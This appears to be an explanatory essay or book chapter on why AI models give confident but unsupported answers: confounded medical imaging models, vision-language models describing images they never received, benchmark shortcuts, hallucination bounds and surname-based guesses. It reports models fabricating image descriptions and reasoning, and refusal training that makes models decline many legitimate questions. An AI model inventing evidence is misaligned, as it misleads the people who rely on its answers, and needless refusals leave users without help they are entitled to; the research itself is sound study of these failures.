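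The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Medical researchers sometimes take results in this range seriously. The breast models' AUC for cancers four years away was 0.64.

The team traced the predictions to confounders, meaning factors connected with both the image and the diet. Clinics differed in their X-ray machines, how they marked their images, and the habits of the people they served. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had already shown that a ResNet18 network could identify the clinical center behind an X-ray from the same project with more than 95% accuracy. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes varied considerably between centers.

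Suppose that two clinics each X-ray 1,000 people, and that 300 avoid beer at the first clinic and 700 at the second. A model that recognizes only the clinic, and predicts "drinks beer" for everyone at the first and "avoids beer" for everyone at the second, is right about 1,400 of the 2,000 people. Its AUC is 0.70. But it cannot tell patients at the same clinic apart, so its AUC at a third clinic would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

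Hill and colleagues tried to remove such clues, but when they took away differences in the clinic or the machine's manufacturer, the models still found other patterns to use, Health Imaging reports. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, describes these attempts as "only marginally successful" in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Hill said that preventing a model from learning one clue led it to learn another that it had previously ignored. The models could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

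NHPR names race, gender, the city and the scanner model as the variables behind the answers, but this list does not fully explain how the models worked. The researchers caution that a network's ability to learn such a variable "merely establishes potential" and does not prove that the network uses it when trained for another task. Glocker and colleagues make the same point about race in diagnostic models.

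The team also produced saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. The maps for refried beans highlighted areas of the knee, and a reader might easily think diet had some subtle effect there. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls these maps spurious. Doctors could compare the marks on the Norwegian mammograms with the site of a later cancer, but they have no similar way to check a heat map over a knee.

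### Which pattern would survive a move

The race models kept most of their accuracy at hospitals that had supplied none of their training images. Any pattern they used must therefore exist in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, which rules out a local token or one clinic's habits. The beer models worked within one research project. Their accuracy depended at least partly on which clinics took part, which machines those clinics owned and who lived nearby, so there is no reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere.

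This difference does not show that the race signal comes from the body. American hospitals share many practices, and if several of them image Black and White patients differently, a model can use that difference at all of them. Its predictions would then be reliable across the United States but still be an artifact by the definition used here, because they would depend on how hospitals treat patients rather than on the patients' chests. Burns and colleagues' results make a single scanner or setting an unlikely source, but a mixture of small differences in bodies and in care could still explain the signal.

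*Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* reports that networks predicted a patient's type of insurance from X-rays without disease, with an AUC of about 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. Insurance type, like beer drinking, is not an anatomical trait, but its signal behaved more like the signal for race. It remained when the researchers trained a model on patients of a single racial group, and age, race and sex were unlikely to explain it. Insurance type is related to income, which could affect both a patient's health and the hospital or ward where they are X-rayed.

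The beer models may not have relied entirely on artifacts either. If a network can estimate a person's sex from a knee X-ray, and men and women in the project differed in how often they avoided beer, the models could have used differences between male and female knees to help predict who avoided it. That part of the prediction might also work at another clinic where men's and women's drinking habits differ in the same way, but it would not show how beer affects the knee.

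## Correct answers about images the model never received

The beer models had knee X-rays to work from, but a model can also answer a question about an X-ray correctly without receiving the X-ray, in which case no pattern in the image can explain the answer. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues examined this behavior in the leading models of the time. They use "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image it never received.

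To measure how often this happens, they built Phantom-0, a set of questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, license plates and paintings. Each question refers to an image, but no image comes with it. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged more than 60% across the categories. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each citing structures a textbook would list.

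The mirage rate depends on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were rarer in the companies' chat apps than in their developer interfaces, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment brought them back.

The invented medical images also tended to show disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image, 200 times each, and told it each time that an image was attached. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

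### The mirage score

Phantom-0 measures only whether a model describes a missing image. To find out how often such answers are right, Asadi and colleagues turned to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. They asked the same questions with and without the images and calculated

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

Across six benchmarks, the four models they tested kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they had no images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones toward the top. *Mirage* gives enough detail to work out the accuracies behind some of these scores:

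| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1, without / with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |

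GPT-5.1's mirage score on MMMU-Pro is 47.9/76.0, or 63%. Some of that is luck, since random guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy and a mirage score of 33%. Luck raises the score more on yes-or-no questions, such as those in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. If a model gets 75% of them right with images, coin flips would give it a mirage score of about 67%. High mirage scores on such a benchmark therefore mean less than they seem to, but luck cannot explain the accuracies in the table, which are all well above what guessing would give.

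Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy more than doubled with images on two benchmarks. Images added 36.7 points to an accuracy of 32.1% on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. These counts may come from a separate run.

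*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study of six models on six medical benchmarks, had already found that leading systems often answer correctly when the images are removed, and that they invent convincing but flawed reasoning.

### A text-only model that beat the image models

A model built for images might use what it learned from pictures even when it answers without one. To rule this out, Asadi and colleagues used a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights. Some of the models they compared it with have hundreds of billions.

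They fine-tuned the text-only Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 public questions and answers from the largest chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 X-ray studies. On questions held back from training, the model outperformed all the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It is unlikely to have memorized the questions before fine-tuning, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 about nine months before the benchmark appeared.

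The text-only model's win over radiologists is less impressive than it sounds. Pal and colleagues compared it with three residents, doctors still training in radiology, who read 200 randomly chosen cases and got 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% right. The model had trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind with the answers supplied. Its score shows that a model can do well on this benchmark without seeing the patient's X-ray.

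This may be partly because Pal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the benchmark's questions and answer options from radiologists' reports, without the images. Any consistent differences in how it worded correct and incorrect options would run through the whole benchmark, and a second language model could learn them. Asadi and colleagues list such biases among the hidden cues that make these benchmarks answerable without the images.

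Phi-3.5, a small image model from Microsoft, got 79.5% of the questions about absent findings right but only 36.4% of those about findings that were present. The wording of questions about absent findings may often reveal the answer, which could explain the gap, but the model may also simply be better at one task than the other.

### How a question can give away its answer

An invented example shows two ways in which this can happen:

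*What does the chest X-ray of this 68-year-old man with fever and a productive cough show?*

- *A. A broken collarbone*
- *B. Mild patchy shadowing in the right lower lung, suggestive of pneumonia*
- *C. A swallowed coin*
- *D. A collapsed left lung*

Anyone who knows that pneumonia causes fever and a cough would choose B. But B is also the longest and most cautiously worded option. If cautious options were usually correct in this benchmark, a model could learn to choose them without knowing any medicine.

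In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction between clues from general knowledge and clues from a benchmark's statistics. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video because most refrigerators are about the same height. Other patterns are specific to the benchmark, and general knowledge doesn't help much with them. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Some questions in another benchmark, CV-Bench, ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is not the closer object in any of the 42 questions that include one.

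To measure how much a model can learn from such regularities, Brown and colleagues divided each benchmark into five parts. They fine-tuned a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every part. Its score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, but stayed at about 34 on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images, so it probably relied mostly on knowledge it already had.

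They also fine-tuned a model that accepts video, using 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them. A developer who tested it only with the videos could easily have mistaken the gain for better spatial understanding.

### An invented description and a real cue

Suppose a model without the X-ray describes shadowing in the man's right lower lung and correctly chooses B. The description is still a fabrication because the model had no image to base it on. It would be unsupported even if the X-ray happened to show that shadowing.

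The cue that led to the answer is real, in that it correlates with the correct option across the benchmark's questions. But it comes from the text, so it provides no evidence about this man's lungs beyond what the question already contains. If the model relied on fever and cough, the same cue would help with real patients, although a doctor would know about those symptoms before ordering the X-ray. If it relied on the wording of option B, the cue is an artifact of the benchmark and would be useless in a clinic, where diagnosis isn't multiple choice.

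A model's explanation often does not show which cue it used. Asadi and colleagues observed that models given no image seldom mentioned a shortcut. The models instead described a picture that would support the answer, which makes these explanations hard to grade.

### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with this instruction in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

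The researchers take this as a sign that the model has at least two ways of operating. When told to guess, it seems to answer cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. When it proceeds as if an image were present, it also seems to use hidden patterns that it would otherwise not use. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred this from the model's answers and did not examine its internal workings.

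A simpler possibility is that the extra instruction makes the prompt look less like the benchmark questions that may have been in the model's training data, and this alone could make learned patterns harder to use. They also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which is consistent with this explanation.

On either explanation, asking models to guess is a poor way to find questions that don't need an image. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still got almost half of the remaining ones right without images.

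Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter called B-Clean. It removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image and without being told to guess. With three models, this left 23% to 26% of the questions in each benchmark. Many of the removed questions may have been good ones, because if three models each picked one of five options at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions.

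The filter also keeps questions whose text points the models toward a wrong answer. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say scores on the filtered questions are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

### Looking for mirages in a model's internal activity

A model may also ignore an image it did receive, and its answer then looks the same as one based on the image. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues tested whether a model's activations differ between these two cases. Their main results come from two downloadable models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

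They first collected examples of both kinds of answer by asking each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer when the image was missing, they labeled its reply with the image "non-mirage-like". These labels are only a rough guide, because a model might examine an image carefully and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it.

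The team then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the activations. A probe could predict labels just by learning which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the label changed with the wording while the image stayed the same.

On VQA-RAD, probes trained on these matched pairs were right 75.0% of the time for Ovis and 72.0% for Qwen, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 61.9% and 59.1%. Results were weaker on the other two benchmarks. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the probe scored 68.0% and the word classifier 66.7%. The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about mirages that the text does not, but these probes are not accurate enough to give a reliable warning about a single answer.

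A different probe, which compared the model's activations with and without the image, did much better, reaching 97.4% accuracy for Ovis on VQA-RAD. But the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing the model's replies with and without the image, and similar replies probably involve similar activations. At least some of this accuracy may therefore come from how they defined a mirage.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They measured how a question's wording changed Ovis's confidence in the correct answer. The wording raised confidence on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but lowered it on VQA-RAD, so mirages there might depend more on imagined images. They present this as a hypothesis because all their evidence is correlational.

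### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to avoid mirages. During training, a model pays a penalty, or loss, when it gives the correct answer a low probability. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The team proves that the best model that ignores images has an average loss that exceeds the lowest possible loss by

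I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" for 99% of patients, and the X-ray always shows which answer is correct. A model that ignores the X-ray and gives "no" a probability of 99% loses only about 0.08 bits per question compared with a perfect reader. If half of the answers were "yes", a model that ignored the X-ray would lose at least a full bit. The more predictable a benchmark's answers are, the less a model gains from learning to use the images.

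Training also rarely includes questions whose image is missing or unrelated, so the model doesn't learn how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had been given the most likely image. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, which could explain why invented medical images so often show disease.

Their remedy, published in October 2026, has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that passes on visual information to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. In the second, the model gets each question four times, with a different image each time: the correct one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same type, and a wrong one of a different type. It learns to answer when given the correct image and to decline otherwise.

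The team applied this to ten models, repeating the training for three of them. In tests with blank and wrong images, mirage rates fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. These rates are not comparable with those from Phantom-0 because they include wrong images as well as missing ones. Another AI model judged the replies, and it tended to count too many mirages when checked against human labels.

Averaged over four training runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same type. A model can detect a blank image without using the question, but to reject another patient's chest X-ray, it has to detect that the details don't fit the question.

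The trained models also declined to answer some questions whose images were correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 3.5% to 25.0% of such questions, depending on the run, compared with 2.6% before training. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate dropped to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of the questions with correct images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A hospital would have to decide how many unnecessary refusals to accept to avoid one invented finding.

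Further tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed which training examples produced the improvement. Fine-tuning on correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77.3%. Including blank and wrong images lowered it to 6.1%, so the model apparently needed to be trained on such images to learn when to decline.

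### Concepts that appear in pure noise

A mirage on a benchmark can rest on a cue in the question. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues studied a case with no cue in *From Noise to Narrative* (NeurIPS 2025). They gave 1.3 million images of random static to CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and recorded its activations.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on those activations. This is a second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few items from a long list:

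x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed direction in the model's activations, each f is the strength of that direction for this input, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. Researchers call a direction a "concept" if it corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a kind of animal.

The autoencoder had been trained only on static. To find out whether its directions meant anything, Suresh and colleagues ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through CLIP and picked out the 16 that activated each direction most strongly. For many directions, these 16 had closely related labels. Some directions could also control the model's output. When the researchers added one of these to the activations for 32 unrelated photographs, CLIP's label changed to the matching concept for all 32.

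Static can thus activate the same internal directions that CLIP uses for real objects. A concept can be active without determining the output, so CLIP might not label the static as one of those objects. If a model did name an object on this basis, it could be right only by luck, because random static contains no information about any object.

Partly scrambled inputs had a similar effect. Cutting photographs into small squares and shuffling them activated up to 38 more concepts than usual in CLIP's middle layers. Shuffling the words of a text activated up to 81 more in Pythia-160M, the small language model from the number-list experiments.

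The team also linked concepts to false content in text. Google's Gemma 2B summarized 1,006 articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (entirely unfaithful). The researchers could predict with 73% accuracy whether a summary would score above or below the median, based on the concepts active while Gemma read the article. When they switched off the ten concepts most strongly linked to unfaithful summaries, the average score among the least faithful quarter fell from 0.91 to 0.72. All of these models are small, and Suresh and colleagues note that the largest models may behave differently.

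## False statements about people, with and without a pattern behind them

A person's name contains almost no information about their birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn.

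Other facts about people follow a loose pattern. Someone whose surname ends in "-kov" is more likely than most people to come from Russia, so a model with no other information about that person can still make a reasonable guess at the country. Even if the guess is wrong, it is based on a useful feature, which is almost never true of a wrong birthday.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models must get facts like birthdays wrong at a predictable rate. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Pretraining tends to make the model calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Similarly, statements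 that a calibrated language model produces with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in text like its training text.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one of the 1,000 at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest do not mention that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same source will therefore concern someone whose birthday is not in the training text about 20% of the time. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

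So a calibrated model that writes 1,000 birthday statements of its own will write about 200 that it has never read. If it only repeated birthdays it had read, it would state them more often than real text does and would not be calibrated. Only one date in 365 is right for each new person, so on average fewer than one of these 200 statements will be true. The model's error rate is therefore just under 20%, almost the same as the share of birthdays that appeared once.

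Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Write s for the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m for the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday), N for the number of training examples, and δ for a measure of how far the model is from being calibrated. With a probability of at least 99%,

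error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If s is 0.20, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% minus δ when N is 100 million, and about 8% minus δ when N is 1 million. The team also showed that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real text is messier, so the researchers expect real error rates to be higher. The proof also assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. The 2023 version instead required that no unseen statement be much more likely than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of its bounds, which makes a weaker assumption about these probabilities, guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough.

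The bound also explains little about many familiar errors. Almost every country's capital appears many times in training text, so s is near zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Books and articles usually appear many times too, because their authors publicize them, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

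The proof also does not mean that every language model must make false statements. A program that looks up answers in a database and replies "I don't know" when it finds none would avoid them, but it would not be calibrated in this sense. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, and this can make the models less calibrated.

When a model invents a stranger's birthday, there is no hidden feature for researchers to find. Nothing a computer could calculate from a name would help predict the date, except perhaps for a few names such as Noel or June.

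### Why tests reward guessing

Further training should teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" would score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

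Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above 75%. Guessing a birthday at random loses almost three points on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on four leading models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had each model answer every question twice and withhold its answer if the two replies disagreed. The error rates below follow from the scores they published:

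| Model | Right / wrong, normal use | Right / wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring in each question and deducted one point for each wrong answer, every model scored higher with the check than without it.

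A consistency check like this works well for birthdays because a model that is guessing tends to give a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did. It works less well if something in the question leads the model to the same wrong answer every time.

### Surnames that predict a birthplace

Kalai and Vempala noticed that patterns would change their result. For example, a model might make fewer errors about what people had for lunch if many of them had predictable habits that it could learn. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied what happens when a pattern is strong but not perfect.

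The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. They linked each surname to a particular value of an attribute. A person received that value with probability ρ, and otherwise received one picked at random from all the possible values. (This ρ is not the measure of usefulness defined earlier.) The researchers trained small language models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people and kept the rest for testing.

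Suppose that ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible birth cities. If a model has never come across a person, its best guess is the city that goes with the surname. The chance that this is right is

0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.901.

The second term is there because a random choice sometimes lands on the same city. Out of 1,000 strangers, the model would get 901 right and 99 wrong. Without the surname, it would get only 10 right.

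No method that looks only at the name and the model's response can tell the 99 wrong guesses from the 901 right ones, so any such method would have an AUC of 0.5. If two strangers have the same surname, the model names the same city for both, with the same confidence, even if only one was born there. First and middle names don't help, because they have no connection with the city.

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose would not discourage these guesses either, unless the threshold were very high. At a threshold of 75%, the surname guess earns an average of 0.901 − 3 × 0.099, or about 0.60 points, and at 90% it still earns about 0.01. A model that puts its chance of being right at 90% is not overconfident.

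### Detectors, refusals and larger models

Wang and colleagues tested five ways of detecting hallucinations. Three measure how uncertain the model was about the words it produced. The fourth uses the model's attention, the mechanism by which it relates words to each other, and the fifth is a probe trained on its activations. Some of the detectors worked well when ρ was zero, but they all got much worse as ρ increased, and at 0.9 most were unreliable. The same happened when the team added the invented people to the training of SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights.

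They also tried refusal training, in which a model learns from examples to reply "I don't know" to questions about strangers. As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and correctly answered fewer questions about people they had been trained on. The appendix shows that nearly all the lost accuracy came from unnecessary refusals, not false answers. The models therefore confused the two groups in both directions.

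Larger models did no better, but Wang and colleagues only compared models with between about 100 million and 1 billion weights. These models are all tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

Their mathematical analysis suggests a reason the problem might persist. They studied a simplified learner that predicts labels of +1 or −1. In some regions, 99% of the labels are the same, and in the rest the labels are random. Given enough data, the learner's output in a region where 99% of labels are +1 approaches 0.98, even for points it has never seen. That is the correct average (0.99 − 0.01), but it is also high enough to be mistaken for knowledge of an individual point. A learner that only memorized its examples would be easy to check because it would give no confident answer about anything new, but it would also have learned nothing general.

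### How the experiment counts lucky guesses

In the main detection test, Wang and colleagues asked the model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of strangers they created by changing those people's middle names. They counted every answer about a stranger as a hallucination, so a lucky guess could never count as right.

These answers are unsupported because the model has no record of the person, but they can still be true. If the strangers had received their birthplaces by the same rule as everyone else, a model that guessed from surnames would have been correct for 90.1% of them in the example above. The detectors therefore had to recognize strangers, which is different from recognizing false statements. Someone with a list of the 10,000 training names could identify every stranger, but the list wouldn't help them find the 99 wrong guesses.

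The experiment still shows that a model can sound equally sure whether it has learned a detail about a person or inferred it from the surname, but it does not show how often such inferences are wrong.

### Familiar associations in leading models

Wang and colleagues studied false answers from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They used SimpleQA, which has a known correct answer for every question, so a lucky guess counts as right.

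Nobody knows ρ for real facts, so as a substitute the team measured how often the people and things named in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those named in the model's usual answer. They divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. When this overlap was greater, the models gave their answers higher confidence ratings and repeated the same answer more consistently in ten attempts. In the two smaller models, every detector did worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing on the fifth of questions with the greatest overlap.

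When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On Wikipedia, the overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong society is 0.0785, about eight times the overlap with the right one (0.0099). Wang and colleagues believe that the model relied on the general link between computer scientists and that association, although it had probably seen the correct fact in training.

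The overlap is only a rough stand-in for a misleading pattern. Two names may appear together because the answer is correct, or because both are famous and the model has read a lot about them. Greater confidence would be reasonable in those cases, but that cannot fully explain why the detectors got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors that keep to the right category

The Adve answer was wrong, but it named an organization that a computer scientist might belong to. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, examined errors of this kind by putting an unrelated sentence before a question. Llama-3 gave the original language of *A Secret* as "French", but as "Japanese" when the question came after a sentence saying that Honda makes the Honda Civic.

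Cheng and colleagues propose that the model first identifies the category of answer the question calls for, here a language, and then combines it with something in the text, such as Honda's home country. The answer changes with the added sentence. For *A Hunting Accident*, the model answered "English" without an added sentence, "Japanese" after one about Toyota, and "Italian" after one about the opera composer Amilcare Ponchielli.

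The researchers paired about 27,600 questions with 3,900 unrelated sentences each. Adding a sentence lowered Llama-3's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but it changed 38.3% of the answers. Many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which an accuracy score does not show.

To see whether the new answers fitted their explanation, the team examined 500 candidate answers that ranked among a model's top three only after they added the unrelated sentence. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the right category, 81.6% used something from the added sentence, and 71.0% did both. The explanation does not cover the other 29%, and the sample does not include errors that models make without an added sentence.

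Measurements inside the models also supported this. Early layers represented the general category, such as "languages", and later layers narrowed it to a particular answer. One set of connections raised the likelihood of the answer suggested by the question, and another did the same for the answer suggested by the added sentence. When the researchers switched off key parts of the second set, the answer could change from "Japanese" back to "French".

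The link between Honda and Japanese is real and would help a model guess what language Honda's founder spoke, but it has nothing to do with *A Secret*. Unlike the surname guess, which is right for most of the people it concerns, this answer applies a sound pattern to the wrong subject. Cheng and colleagues also found cases in which the same process led to a correct answer, which a grader would have no reason to question.

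### Relationships that the data do not support

The associations described so far were real, even when the model misapplied them. A model's answer may also include a relationship that isn't in the data. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with human volunteers on three tasks adapted from psychology in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, with 100 people per task and 100 answers from each model.

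In the first task, participants read 39 statements about the behavior of two animal communities. The larger community had 18 good actions and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions were identical. Participants then chose a teammate from either community. The second task had the same design, but with good and bad news about two companies, and participants had to invest in one of them. In the third, they read about events that might or might not be connected, such as a coworker's burst of emails and a promotion decision. They rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

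| Task | Neutral answer | People | Average of nine models | Models with a stronger effect than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 50% | 46% | 15% | 9 |
| Chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 31% | 6 |
| Rated the events as connected | 4.00 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 8 |

There were exceptions. Gemma-2-9b chose the smaller company 66% of the time, and a small DeepSeek model rated the ambiguous events as slightly less connected than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect, but on average it stayed above the human level.

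The first two tasks are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Eighteen good actions out of 26 are a more reliable record than 9 out of 13, so a cautious participant has some reason to prefer the larger community. Also, 100 answers from one model can't be treated like answers from 100 people, because a model that always settles ties the same way will choose one side almost every time, however slight its preference.

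Mai and colleagues partly addressed this with a further test. They gave the larger group a slightly worse record than the smaller one, for example 16 good actions and 8 bad ones against 9 good and 4 bad. Four models each did both tasks, and in seven of the eight cases they still chose the larger group significantly more often. When the groups were the same size, most choices were close to even, so the models were not simply favoring a name.

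The models could also tell strong evidence from weak in the third task. The four models' average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.7 when the order of events counted against a connection, and above 6.6 when records proved one. The models overstated the connection mainly when the evidence was ambiguous, with ratings from 4.6 to 6.2.

### A fact about a group and a claim about a person

In the surname example, about 90% of people with a given surname were born in the same city, which anyone with the 20,000 profiles could confirm by counting. But the statement "She was born in that city" is false for about one in ten of them. A model that gives only the city turns a fact about the group into a claim about one person, and the listener cannot tell that the model never had a record of her.

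A model that guesses birthplaces from surnames also makes its errors about the same people each time. It will be wrong about the 99 in every 1,000 who were born somewhere unusual for their name, and asking again will not correct this. For the other 901, it makes a true statement that no record supports. A model that picks birthdays at random will instead be wrong about nearly everyone, but in a different way each time.

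A more careful reply would be "probably this city, going by the surname". That is true of the whole group, including the exceptions, and the listener can see what the guess is based on. A similar reply about a birthday would be of little use, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a date.

Once someone has named these patterns, people can check most of them, but not the faint changes in the relabeled photographs. They can look up where a surname is common, and they know that computer scientists often belong to the Association for Computing Machinery. The sentence about Honda that came before the question about *A Secret* explains the otherwise baffling answer "Japanese".

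## True statements that graders marked as hallucinations

Some true statements, unlike a lucky guess from a surname, have a record to support them. A grader may still mark them as hallucinations because the grader didn't check that record or relied on another that is incomplete or wrong.

### Facts that the article left out

For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had four models write one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Three trained annotators marked every word or phrase that the article did not support. All three marked at least one word in 73% to 79% of the summaries, depending on the model, and in 77% of the journalists' own one-sentence summaries. The journalists had written theirs as introductions to the articles and often included facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. The models had trained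 on about 204,000 articles paired with such introductions, so they had many examples from which to learn to add facts.

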